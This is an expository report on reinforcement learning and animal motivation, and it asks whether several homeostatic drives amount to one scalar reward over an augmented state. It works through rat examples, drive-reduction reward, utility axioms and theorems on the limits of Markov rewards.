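# Is motivation by several drives formally just a scalar reward with internal state?

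## Rewards, drives and outcomes: the terms of the question

An animal that is both hungry and thirsty has two motives. Reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how agents learn to act from rewards, can describe them in two ways. On the scalar account, hunger and thirst are two more facts about the animal's situation, and the animal maximises a single quantity, reward, whose size depends on them. On the vector account, the animal keeps separate estimates of the food and water each course of action will bring, and weights them by its current hunger and thirst.

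A defender of the scalar account can reply that the separate estimates are just scalar reward with hunger and thirst included in the state. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "just" means, and also on a few technical terms, at least one of which means different things to different authors.

Consider a rat in a test chamber with a food hopper and a water spout. It is 3 units short of food and 2 units short of water. A pellet removes 1 unit of the food deficit and a sip removes 1 unit of the water deficit. Neither affects the other deficit.

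### States, actions and reward

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent (the learner and decision-maker) is in some state (a description of its situation) and picks an action. The rat at the spout, for example, might drink, walk to the hopper or groom. One step later, the agent receives a reward and enters a new state. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each available action in every state.

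Reward in this framework is always a single number, although states and actions can be long lists of numbers. The chapter's reward hypothesis is the conjecture that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal. Sutton and Barto defend the idea mainly by its record in practice, and they allow that the framework may not usefully represent every problem of learning to make decisions. The scalar account applies the same conjecture to a creature with several needs.

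The agent is after reward over the long run, so the quantity to maximise is the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters. A value function assigns to each state the expected return from starting there and following a given policy. For a hungry rat, standing near the hopper has a high value if its policy is to eat and a low value if its policy is to groom.

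A state is Markov if it includes everything about the past that affects the future. Suppose we describe the rat's state by its location alone. Its first and tenth pellets come at the same place and after the same action, but the tenth is worth much less to it. The reward therefore depends on how much the rat has already eaten, which this state leaves out. Adding the food deficit to the state, which is called state augmentation, fixes this. A reward that depends only on the current state and action is a Markov reward.

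Hunger can count as part of the agent's "environment", since the formalism already treats the rest of the body similarly. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change at will as outside the agent. This includes muscles, skeleton and sense organs, and also reward, even though an animal presumably computes its rewards inside its body. It also includes an empty stomach, since the rat cannot fill it by deciding to. "Environment" in this technical sense therefore covers both the body and the chamber, and "surroundings" is a safer word for the chamber alone.

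### Stored values and planning

The agent does not know the values at the outset and has to learn them. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, does this by correcting each estimate a little towards the one that follows it. After each step the agent computes a prediction error,

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state),

and adds αδ to its estimate V for the current state, where the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. A positive δ means that things went better than the agent expected.

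Suppose a light comes on, the hopper opens one step later, and the rat eats a pellet that gives it a reward of 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let all estimates start at zero. On the first trial, the error at the light is zero because the hopper's value is still zero. The error at the hopper is 1, so the hopper's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the error at the light is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the light's value rises to 0.225. Over further trials, the hopper's value approaches 1, the light's value approaches 0.9, and the errors approach zero.

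These are cached values: stored estimates of future reward that only further experience can change. Now feed the rat until pellets are worth 0 to it, and switch on the light. The prediction error at the light is 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, so the light keeps its old value of 0.9 and the rat still approaches. It then eats a pellet that it does not want, and the hopper's value drops to 0.5. Only on the following trial does the light's value begin to fall, to 0.675. (This assumes that the rat files its estimates by its surroundings alone. If the state includes hunger, "light while full" is a separate entry, and what it contains depends on what the rat has learned while full.)

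An agent that plans instead learns a model of what leads to what. At the moment of choice, it can work out that the light leads to the hopper and the hopper to a pellet it doesn't want, so the light's value is 0 on the first trial after the meal. Researchers call such methods model-based, and methods that rely on cached values model-free. Planning requires computation at every decision, and any mistakes in the model can affect the agent's choices.

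Rats seem to do both. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely and then made some of them ill with lithium chloride. When the lever was returned, no longer delivering pellets, the rats that had been ill pressed it less from the start, although none of them had ever felt sick after a press. A year later Adams reported that pairing the pellets with illness sharply reduced pressing after 100 rewarded presses but made little difference after 500. Because the rats were made ill rather than sated, these experiments bear on changes of need only by analogy.

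In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan treat the two modes as a trade-off between computational simplicity and flexible, efficient use of experience. They link the competing systems to the prefrontal cortex and to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain. In *A normative perspective on motivation*, Niv, Joel and Dayan define motivation as a mapping from outcomes to utilities, or from what an animal gets to how much good it does the animal. On that definition, hunger can easily direct a planner, which can look up the current worth of food, but it is much harder to see how hunger directs a habit. They suggest that habits steer an animal properly only in the motivational states that held during training. A revaluation is a change in how much an animal wants an outcome, caused by a change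 inside its body, and the two accounts differ most visibly over how an animal handles one.

### Needs, outcomes and the word "drive"

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) represents the body as a point in a space with one axis for each regulated variable, such as glucose level or temperature. The point's position is the internal state, H, and its ideal position is the set point, H*. A need is the deviation of one variable from its own set point, so the rat has a need of 3 for food and 2 for water.

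An outcome vector lists how much of each kind of thing an event delivers. In the order (food, water), a pellet is (1, 0), a sip is (0, 1), and a piece of wet fruit might be (0.5, 0.5). The new internal state is the old one plus the outcome vector, so one pellet takes the rat's deficits from (3, 2) to (2, 2). A fourth pellet would take its food level 1 unit past the set point, and a surplus is also a deviation. In the model of *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), an agent that keeps consuming past the set point receives negative reward.

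To learn, the agent needs a state that covers both its body and its surroundings. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) combine the internal and external state spaces to form the full state, though they note that the boundary between internal and external is often hard to draw.

Scalarization turns several quantities into one number, and there are many ways to do it. Adding the rat's two needs gives 5. Treating them as the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle and measuring the straight-line distance gives √(3² + 2²), about 3.61. Suppose a second rat is 4 units short of food and not thirsty. Our rat is worse off by addition, 5 against 4, but the second rat is worse off by straight-line distance, 4 against 3.61. Which rat is in greater trouble therefore depends on how the needs are combined, and requiring a single number doesn't determine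 that.

An agent can also let its largest need take over instead of combining its needs. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), a survey, describes both designs. An agent can include every bodily variable in its state and learn one general set of action values (estimates of the return from taking a given action in a given state), or it can include only the dominant need and learn a separate set of action values for that need. Under the second design, our rat would use its food values and ignore its thirst until its food deficit had fallen far enough.

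The word "drive" is used inconsistently. It goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull, whose drive reduction theory of 1943 treated the easing of bodily needs as a main cause of learning. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) defines an animal's drive as a measure of how far its internal state has strayed from the set point, so the whole animal has a single drive. Keramati and Gutkin define it the same way, but a few pages later they describe the inhibitory effect of "irrelevant drives", meaning other needs, such as hunger when the reward is sex. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* defines a drive as the gap in a single variable and calls the combined figure "overall drive". By that definition our rat has two drives, of 3 and 2, while by Keramati and Gutkin's it has one.

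Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, use "drive" in yet another sense. Their "motivational drive", m_i, is the number they multiply rewards of type i by. It is closely related to a need, and they suggest setting it in proportion to the distance from the set point, which would give our rat weights of 3 for food and 2 for water. But it is a multiplier rather than a deviation, and it can be negative, as it would be for salt in an animal that already has too much.

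This report distinguishes three quantities. A need is the deviation of one variable from its set point. The total drive, D(H), is one number for the distance of the whole internal state from its set point. The need weight, m_i, is the multiplier on outcomes of type i. Without these distinctions, "the animal reduces its drive" could mean that it has eased its hunger or that it has improved its overall condition. An animal can do the first without the second. For example, a very salty meal may cut the food deficit by 1 but raise the water deficit by 2.

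### Four things "just" can mean

The claim that multi-drive motivation is "just" scalar reward can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that for any agent with separate food and water values, some scalar reward over the augmented state has the same optimal policy. This is easy to prove. For any fixed rule for acting that depends only on the current state, including hunger and thirst, we can define a reward that is 1 whenever the agent follows the rule and 0 whenever it departs from it. The rule is then optimal, but this construction explains almost nothing about why the rat eats.

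A stronger claim is that one scalar reward reproduces the ranking of all behaviours. Suppose one reward function gives eating, drinking and grooming returns of 3, 2 and 0, and another gives them 3, 0 and 2. An agent with either function eats as long as the food hopper works, so we can't tell the two agents apart by their choices. If the hopper jams, the first agent drinks and the second grooms. Agreement on the whole ranking guarantees agreement on the best option, but not the reverse.

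The claim may instead be about learning: that the two agents change their estimates in the same way, from the same experience and at the same speed. This claim is disputed. Millidge and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of separately learned values equals the single TD value as long as the need weights stay constant. They also accept that one could put hunger and thirst into the state and run ordinary TD learning. But they object that such a learner would need far more training and might fail to adjust at once to a need it had never had before. They can therefore accept much of the scalar account of optimal behaviour and still reject it as an account of learning.

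How many values an agent learns is a separate question from whether it plans ahead, so the scalar account doesn't imply cached values and the vector account doesn't imply planning. Keramati and Gutkin use a single reward throughout, yet they describe both model-free and model-based versions of their agent. The agent in *Reward Bases* keeps several values and caches all of them.

Finally, "just" may refer to the brain, and mean that the brain itself uses a single reward signal. No theorem about behaviour can establish this, because different circuits can compute the same total. For example, (3 × 4) + (3 × 5) and 3 × (4 + 5) both equal 27, but the first calculation passes through 12 and 15, and the second through 9. In the brain, researchers can look for such intermediate values by studying neurons. According to the dominant theory of dopamine, a chemical messenger central to reward learning,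 cells in the midbrain signal the prediction error δ. If the brain learns one overall value, these cells should respond to food and water according to how much the animal wants each. If it learns separate values, as Millidge and colleagues propose, some of the cells should respond more strongly to food and others to water, even when the animal wants the two equally.

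## How a scalar reward can be built from hunger and thirst

A reward given simply for following a rule has nothing to do with food or water. A better case for the scalar account would derive the reward from the animal's needs. The argument is that these needs are functions of the animal's internal state, which we can include in the state of the decision process. The reward then depends only on the current state, the action and the outcome, so the animal faces an ordinary Markov decision process and one scalar reward is enough.

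### Which steps are definitions

Needs are functions of the internal state by definition, since we measure them from set points. Whether bodies have set points is an empirical question. According to the rival settling-point theory, a stable body weight is just the point where opposing processes balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that we can describe such a system with an energy function that is lowest at the balance point, and then treat that point as the set point. Much of what follows depends on how steeply the function rises on either side of that point, which their reply leaves open.

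Modellers can always, mathematically, add an animal's internal variables to the state. The empirical question is which variables to add. If a food pellet takes an hour to reach the blood, two rats with the same blood glucose have different futures when only one has just eaten, so the state must include the contents of the stomach too. The animal's learning system must also have access to these variables, as it does to lights and tones. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011) cites evidence that it has this access, since animals can learn responses that depend on a motivational state, such as a drug-induced one.

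Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022), in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, simulated a mouse whose sodium level affected its reward but was not part of the state it learned from. The mouse started at a sodium level of 0, with a set point of 50, and could drink salt water or do nothing. It stored a single value for each action, regardless of its sodium level. After about 80 trials its sodium passed the set point, drinking began to earn negative rewards, and the value of doing nothing rose. By about trial 140 its sodium had fallen enough for the value of drinking to rise again. The mouse regulated its sodium, but it had to relearn both values each time its sodium crossed the set point. With sodium in the state, it could have kept separate values for depletion and surplus. The agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) learn from the same kind of reward but do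 observe their internal state.

The reward depends only on the state, action and outcome, again by definition. If the outcome is uncertain, we can average the reward over the possible outcomes. For example, if a lever delivers a pellet on half of all presses and otherwise does nothing, the expected reward for a press is half the reward for a pellet.

The empirical claim is that animals' brains use the reward we have defined. A referee of Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper objected that their definition of drive already assumes the link between reward and bodily stability that they go on to prove. The objection is fair, but the proof still shows what an animal would achieve by maximising this reward. Only experiments can show whether animals maximise it.

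We also need a rule for combining hunger with thirst before we can conclude that one scalar reward is enough. Keramati and Gutkin simply propose a rule. The next section covers utility theorems, which specify which preferences such a rule can express.

### From total drive to reward

Their total drive is

D(H) = (|h*₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |h*₂ − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m),

where hᵢ is the current level of variable i and h*ᵢ is its set point. A larger n makes large deviations count for more relative to small ones, and a larger m compresses the total. If n and m are both 1, D is the plain sum of the needs. If both are 2, D is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the set point. With n = 2 and m = 1, D is the sum of the squared needs.

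The reward for an outcome K is the fall in total drive that it causes:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K).

If D is the sum of the squared deficits, the rat, 3 units short of food and 2 short of water, starts at D = 3² + 2² = 13. Eating a pellet would reduce its deficits to 2 and 2, where D = 8, so the reward would be 5. A sip of water would instead reduce them to 3 and 1, where D = 10, for a reward of 3. Once the rat has eaten the pellet, the reward for either another pellet or a sip is 3. The reward for a pellet has fallen from 5 to 3 under the same reward function because the rat's internal state has changed.

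Printed versions of the equation disagree. The 2014 article gives m = n = 1 as the Euclidean case, but the correct value is 2, as in the 2011 paper and in Keramati and Gutkin's accepted manuscript. The 2011 paper also requires m > n > 2 for the behavioural results described below, whereas Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1 in 2014. Only the later condition works. With a single need, D is that need raised to the power n/m. If m is larger than n, each further unit of hunger adds less to D than the one before, so a pellet is worth less to a hungrier rat.

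### Why maximising this reward keeps the body stable

Write D₀ for the total drive at the start, D₁ for the total drive one step later, and so on. The return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every term after D₀ appears twice. The agent loses D₁ on the first step and gets back γD₁ on the next, for a net loss of (1 − γ)D₁. It loses γD₂ and gets back γ²D₂, for a net loss of γ(1 − γ)D₂. Collecting terms gives

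Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive whenever γ is below 1, so it can raise the return only by lowering the discounted sum of future drives. The policy that maximises reward therefore also minimises deviation. When outcomes are uncertain, the same holds for expected values. Keramati and Gutkin prove the result for paths that end at the set point. It also holds for an endless path if D stays bounded, because the leftover term then shrinks to zero. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* extends the proof to continuous time.

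Suppose the rat takes three pellets and two sips, one per step, with γ = 0.9. The order makes a difference:

| Order | Total drive after each step | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pellet, pellet, pellet, sip, sip | 8, 5, 4, 1, 0 | 5, 3, 1, 3, 1 | 11.35 |
| Pellet, pellet, sip, pellet, sip | 8, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 5, 3, 3, 1, 1 | 11.52 |

The discounted sums of future drives are 16.47 for the first order and 14.85 for the second. Subtracting a tenth of each from 13 gives the two returns. The rat gets a higher return by drinking before it finishes eating, because that lowers its total drive sooner.

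At γ = 1, both orders earn exactly 13 because the factor 1 − γ is zero and the return is the initial drive minus the final drive. A rat that starved itself for days, then ate and drank until it returned to the set point, would also earn 13. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walk in the hills. If every climb and descent counts equally whenever it comes, the total depends only on where the walk starts and ends. They conclude that an animal must discount future rewards for reward-seeking to keep its body stable.

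That conclusion holds only for a reward defined as a *change* in drive. An agent that received −D at every step could add up its rewards over a day without discounting, and the self-starving rat would still come out behind. We can see why by splitting the drive-reduction reward in two:

Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁ = (Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁) − (1 − γ)Dₜ₊₁.

The discounted sum of the part in brackets is D₀ whatever the agent does. Researchers call this kind of term reward shaping and add it to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues notes the connection between shaping and homeostatic reward. Only the last part, a small penalty on total drive, makes some policies better than others, and it vanishes at γ = 1.

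The referees also doubted that this explains why animals discount. One suggested that an uncertain future was a more plausible reason, and noted that an animal whose temperature has reached 45°C cannot recover to collect the reward for cooling down. Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only possible explanation. In their simulations with a single internal variable, agents that did not discount still stayed within bounds, so the failure at γ = 1 concerns which policies are optimal and does not necessarily affect how a learner behaves.

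Discounting leads to a testable prediction. If an animal can have both an outcome that reduces its deviation and one that increases it, it should take the helpful one first.

### Need weights as an approximation

For the sum of squares, we can compare the vector account's weighted sum directly with the drive-reduction reward. If the rat receives k_f units of food and k_w units of water, its reward is

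3² − (3 − k_f)² + 2² − (2 − k_w)² = 6k_f + 4k_w − (k_f² + k_w²).

The first two terms are a drive-weighted sum, with a weight of 6 for food and 4 for water, each twice the corresponding need. The bracket at the end, which is not part of that sum, equals 1 for either a pellet or a sip, so the reward is 5 instead of 6 for a pellet and 3 instead of 4 for a sip.

The weighted sum is the first-order approximation to the reward. It multiplies the slope of the drive function D at the current internal state by the amount received. Keramati and Gutkin derive this approximation for the general form of their drive function, and note that several earlier models, which made reward proportional to deprivation, amount to the same approximation.

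The weighted sum is very accurate for small amounts. For a tenth of a pellet, the exact reward is 0.59 and the weighted sum gives 0.6. For large amounts it can be badly wrong. A meal of 6 units takes the rat from 3 units short of food to 3 units over, so the exact reward is zero, while the weighted sum gives 36. Keramati and Gutkin propose this difference as an experimental test. If animals compute the exact reward, the value of a meal should rise with its size up to a peak (here 9, at 3 units) and then fall, whereas with a weighted sum it should keep rising.

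The missing term also produces risk aversion. A guaranteed pellet gives a reward of 5, while an equal chance of no pellets or two gives either 0 or 8, an average of 4. The weighted sum is 6 on average for both options, so an agent that relied on it would be indifferent between them.

A defender of the vector account can reasonably reply that animals eat in bites. Suppose the rat eats its pellet in ten bites and updates its food weight after each one. The weight falls from 6 to 4.2 by the last bite, and the weighted rewards add up to 5.1. With smaller bites, the total approaches 5. Most of the error comes from keeping the weights fixed while the need changes.

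### How thirst lowers the reward of food

When the total drive is the sum of the squared deficits, a pellet gives the rat a reward of 5 however thirsty it is. The squared water deficit is the same before and after the pellet, so it cancels out. The reward splits exactly into a part for food and a part for water, so this particular scalar reward would fit easily into a vector account.

With straight-line distance, by contrast, thirst makes food less rewarding, even though the pellet does not reduce thirst. The pellet brings the rat from √13 ≈ 3.61 to √8 ≈ 2.83 away from its set point, a reward of about 0.78. If the rat were not thirsty at all, the same pellet would reduce the distance from 3 to 2, a reward of 1. At a water deficit of 10, the reward would be only about 0.24. Thirst increases the sum under the square root, and the larger that sum is, the less the root changes when food reduces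 the sum by a fixed amount.

Independent need weights cannot reproduce this. If the weight for food depends only on hunger, a pellet is worth the same at every level of thirst. A vector account can reproduce it by making the food weight depend on thirst as well. For small amounts of food, the right weight is 3/√13, or about 0.83, for our hungry and thirsty rat, and 1 for a rat that is only hungry. But whatever sets that weight must then take every need into account, so the food system is less separate than it looked.

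The effect appears only in some choices. Squaring a distance doesn't change which of two distances is larger, so both versions of D always agree on which single outcome is best. They can disagree when the rat has to weigh an outcome against something else, such as effort. If the effort of pressing a lever subtracts 0.9 from the reward, a rat that uses straight-line distance will press for a pellet when it isn't thirsty, but not when it is 2 units short of water. We therefore learn more from how hard animals will work for food than from whether they pick food over water.

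Most of the experiments that Keramati and Gutkin cite suggest that drives interact. Thirst impairs learned responses for food, both during training and after the food stops, and hunger suppresses responses for water. A calcium deficit reduces the appetite for phosphorus, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. These findings are evidence against fully independent weights, but they don't show that bodies use straight-line distance.

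*Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* derives the same effect in continuous time. Less intuitively, it also derives that once an animal has overeaten, thirst makes further eating less punishing. The mathematics had included the interaction since 2011, but according to Uchida and colleagues, earlier simulations used only one internal variable at a time. They simulated water and sodium together and reproduced the results of experiments in which the two appetites affected each other.

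### What the reward explains about behaviour

Keramati and Gutkin also wanted their definition of reward to reflect that larger rewards are worth more and that food is worth more to a hungrier animal. The evidence comes from progressive-ratio schedules, in which each reward requires more lever presses than the last until the animal gives up. Rats keep pressing longer for larger rewards and when they are hungrier.

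With straight-line distance, hunger doesn't always make food more rewarding. A rat that isn't thirsty earns 1 from a pellet whether it is 3 units short of food or 10. For the reward to increase with hunger in this case too, n has to be larger than m. With n = 4 and m = 2, our rat earns 4.19 from a pellet. It would earn 5 if it were not thirsty, and 7 if it were not thirsty and were 4 units short of food.

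These matches are only in direction, and many other functions would produce them too. A referee complained that the quantitative results in the paper's first version seemed to come from tuning unconstrained parameters, and Keramati and Gutkin responded by adding five testable predictions.

Anticipation is a harder test, because the animal acts before it has any need. In a 1980 experiment, Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance, and Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned to do the same.

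A smaller example shows why warming up in advance can give a higher return. Suppose a cue tells an animal that it is about to lose 2 degrees, after which it will recover. Let D be the squared deviation and γ be 0.9. If the animal waits, its deviation stays at 0, then goes to −2, then back to 0, for a return of −0.36. If it first shivers until it is 1 degree too warm, its deviation goes to +1, then −1, then 0, for a return of −0.19. Shivering early is better here because squaring makes one deviation of 2 degrees count more than two deviations of 1 degree. With plain distance in place of squares, waiting is slightly better (−0.18 against −0.19), so the explanation depends on the shape of D as well as on foresight.

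Any model that multiplies learned values by the animal's *present* need has trouble explaining anticipation. When the cue comes, the animal is at its set point, so the weight on the learned value is zero. Keramati and Gutkin raise this objection against incentive salience theory, which adjusts the learned value of a cue by a factor that depends on the current internal state. A vector account would have to set its weights by the animal's expected needs.

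Food is rewarding long before the body has absorbed it, so Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the animal estimates K from taste and other sensations and computes its reward from the estimate. This fits a 1969 experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water by mouth, but not for the same amount of water delivered straight into the stomach. Relying on estimates also limits the equivalence proof, because maximising reward minimises deviation only if the estimates are right on average. Saccharin can make them wrong because it tastes nutritious but isn't.

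Yoshida and colleagues extend the theory and relax it, requiring only that the drive function be lowest at the set point and rise as the body moves away from it. They also describe the resulting agents as loss-averse, in line with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. With squared needs, our rat does lose 7 in reward from a further unit of hunger and gain only 5 from a pellet. But in prospect theory, people also gamble to avoid losses. The rat would not, because a certain loss of one unit of food lowers its reward by 7, while an even chance of losing two units or none lowers it by 8 on average.

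The review's most useful addition concerns needs that affect each other. In the original equations, an outcome adds to each internal variable. In a real body, correcting one deviation may require making another worse for a while. During an infection, for instance, a fever moves body temperature away from its set point but helps the immune state return to normal. An agent that responded only to the immediate change in drive would avoid the fever, but one that maximises the discounted sum can accept it if the later recovery is large enough and comes soon enough.

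## Which preferences over several needs one scalar reward can express

The drive-reduction reward combines two needs into one scalar, but an animal could trade food against water in many other ways. It might put water first and use food only to break ties, or care only about whichever it has had less of. Whether a scalar reward can express such preferences depends on whether they meet a few conditions, most of which mathematicians and economists have known since the 1940s.

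### From preferences to rewards

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to establish exactly when Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis holds. They start from preferences instead of rewards, and treat a goal as a ranking of lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible histories with a probability for each, and a history is the sequence of everything an agent has observed and done. The ranking doesn't depend on how the environment works, although the environment limits which lotteries the agent can get.

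John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed four axioms for preference rankings. Suppose a rat can have a pellet, a sip of water or a piece of fruit.

Completeness means that the rat can compare any two lotteries, even if it is indifferent between them. If it is indifferent between a pellet and a sip of water, adding a crumb to the pellet should make it prefer the food. A rat that couldn't compare food with water might still be undecided after the crumb. Assigning a single number to each option could not represent that rat's preferences, because any two numbers can be compared.

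Transitivity means that if the rat prefers the pellet to the sip and the sip to the fruit, it prefers the pellet to the fruit.

Independence concerns choices that involve chance. Suppose a coin toss gives the rat fruit on tails, and the rat can choose whether it gets a pellet or a sip on heads. If it prefers a guaranteed pellet to a guaranteed sip, independence requires it to choose the pellet here too, whatever the probability of heads.

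Continuity rules out infinitely large differences in value. If the rat prefers a pellet to a sip and a sip to nothing, some probability of a pellet is as good as a guaranteed sip. Our rat is 3 units short of food and 2 short of water. With squared needs, a pellet is worth 5 and a sip is worth 3, so that probability is 0.6.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Bowling and colleagues then define the reward for an event as the change it makes to the utility of the whole history:

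r(event; history) = u(history + event) − u(history).

When we add these rewards, the intermediate utilities cancel, and the sum is the utility of the full history minus that of the empty one. So one scalar reward can express any preferences that satisfy the four axioms, no matter how many needs those preferences reflect. But the reward may depend on the agent's entire history, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

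The drive-reduction reward is an instance of this definition. Let the utility of a history be minus the total drive at its end. A pellet then raises utility by D(H) − D(H + K), which is Keramati and Gutkin's reward. With discounting, each change is also multiplied by γ for every step already taken. The rat doesn't need to remember its meals, because they affect the reward only through its internal state. A pellet and a sip, in either order, leave it with deficits of 2 and 1, and another pellet is then worth 3.

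For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take an event, such as eating a pellet, and any two histories that might follow it, A and B. The axiom requires that

u(pellet, then A) − u(pellet, then B) = γ × [u(A) − u(B)],

with the same γ for every choice of A and B. Eating the pellet first may shrink the difference between the two continuations, but only by a fixed factor. If B is the empty history, with a utility of zero, the equation becomes u(pellet, then A) = r(pellet) + γu(A), which is the usual formula for a return. The factor γ may differ from one event to another.

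Preferences over bare lists of meals fail this test because a first pellet would require two different values of γ. Without discounting, a pellet is worth 5 and a sip 3 at the start, but each is worth 3 after a first pellet. If A is a pellet and B is a sip, the difference in value falls from 2 to 0, so γ would have to be 0. If A is a sip and B is nothing, the difference is 3 both before and after the first pellet, so γ would have to be 1.

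State augmentation removes the conflict, because pellets eaten at different deficits then count as different events. A minor drawback is that the axioms apply to all sequences of events, so the rat must now have preferences over impossible ones, such as eating twice at a food deficit of 3 without getting hungrier in between.

### Weighted sums and strict priorities

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that minimises its hunger, for example, needs perception to identify good nuts and memory to find the ones it has hidden. They distinguished this hypothesis from the reward hypothesis, which is about goals and not abilities. But they also claimed that one scalar signal can represent goals that involve weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over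 time, and risk-averse or risk-seeking utilities.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a linear weighting of objectives rules out some sensible compromises. Suppose our rat can take one of three paths. One leads to 5 units of food, another to 5 units of water, and the third to 2 units of each. Neither of the other paths gives more of both than the third, so the third is a reasonable choice. If food has weight w and water has weight 1 − w, the third path always scores 2, while the better of the other two scores at least 2.5, so no choice of weights favours the third path.

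The drive-reduction reward does favour the mixed path. With squared needs, the food path leaves the rat with 2 units too much food and 2 too little water, for a reward of 5. The water path leaves it with 3 units too little food and 3 too much water, for a reward of −5. The mixed path leaves it 1 unit short of food, for a reward of 12. So this objection counts against fixed weights on *amounts* of food and water, but not against scalar rewards in general.

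A scalar reward can express trade-offs between needs that change with context, as long as the state is augmented to include that context. This answers a further objection from Vamplew and colleagues, that these trade-offs are not fixed. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the same point about state augmentation, even though it argues against the reward hypothesis overall.

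Strict priorities are a more serious problem. Suppose the rat compares options by water alone and considers food only when the water is equal. This is called a lexicographic ranking. If the rat can get only whole sips and at most ten pellets, a reward of 11 per sip and 1 per pellet reproduces the ranking. But a 1% chance of a sip is then worth only 0.11, less than one pellet, while a rat that strictly put water first would give up all ten pellets for that chance. With a larger reward for water, the same failure still occurs at smaller probabilities.

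Continuity is the axiom that fails. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it outweighs everything else. Suppose that outcome is death, and that the rat prefers a full meal to a crumb when both are safe. If the meal carries any risk of death, however small, the rat prefers the safe crumb, so no level of risk makes the two equally good.

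Hausner showed in the 1950s that if we drop continuity but keep the other three axioms, utility becomes a list of numbers compared in order. Shakerinava and colleagues extend his theorem to sequences of events, in which each event has its own list of rewards. Adding state variables cannot restore a scalar reward, because the problem already arises in a single choice with no history.

Animals probably do not have strict priorities of this kind, though. An animal that put avoiding death strictly first would not accept even a slightly higher risk of death in order to mate, yet males of many species fight over mates. Such behaviour would fit better with a very large but finite weight on survival, which a scalar reward can include.

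### Skalse and Abate's theorem

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a more general limit. Suppose an agent receives separate rewards for food and water, and some rule ranks all policies using only their expected return in food and their expected return in water. A scalar Markov reward can produce the same ranking only if a weighted sum of the food and water rewards, with constant weights, also produces it.

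The proof relies on expected returns being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, counting later occasions for less. A Markov reward gives each state-action pair a number, and the expected return is the sum over pairs of each pair's frequency times its number. J_f, J_w and the return from any scalar reward are therefore all linear in the same frequencies. If the scalar return depends only on J_f and J_w, it must be a linear function of them.

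Skalse and Abate compare this to John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about groups. If a group and its members all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

Their theorem excludes lexicographic priorities, the max-min rule (which ranks policies by the smaller of J_f and J_w), rules that count how many needs reach a minimum, and rules that maximise food provided that water reaches a minimum. The only exceptions are degenerate cases. For example, if J_f is smaller than J_w under every policy, the max-min rule just maximises food.

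They require the scalar reward to match the whole ranking of policies, not only the best one, because a learner in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy.

The theorem does not by itself refute the scalar account, because Skalse and Abate hold the states, transitions and discount factor fixed and change only the reward, whereas the scalar account adds internal variables such as hunger to the state. For example, a reward that multiplies food by current hunger is not a constant-weight sum, but it is an ordinary Markov reward once the state includes hunger.

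State augmentation does not avoid the theorem's limits entirely, however, because the theorem also applies to the larger state. If the rat ranks policies by the smaller of two *expected* returns, the rule is still nonlinear after we add hunger, thirst or a full record of its meals to the state. Augmentation can help when a preference depends on what the animal actually gets, but not when it depends on a nonlinear combination of expected returns.

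### Preferences that extra state can repair

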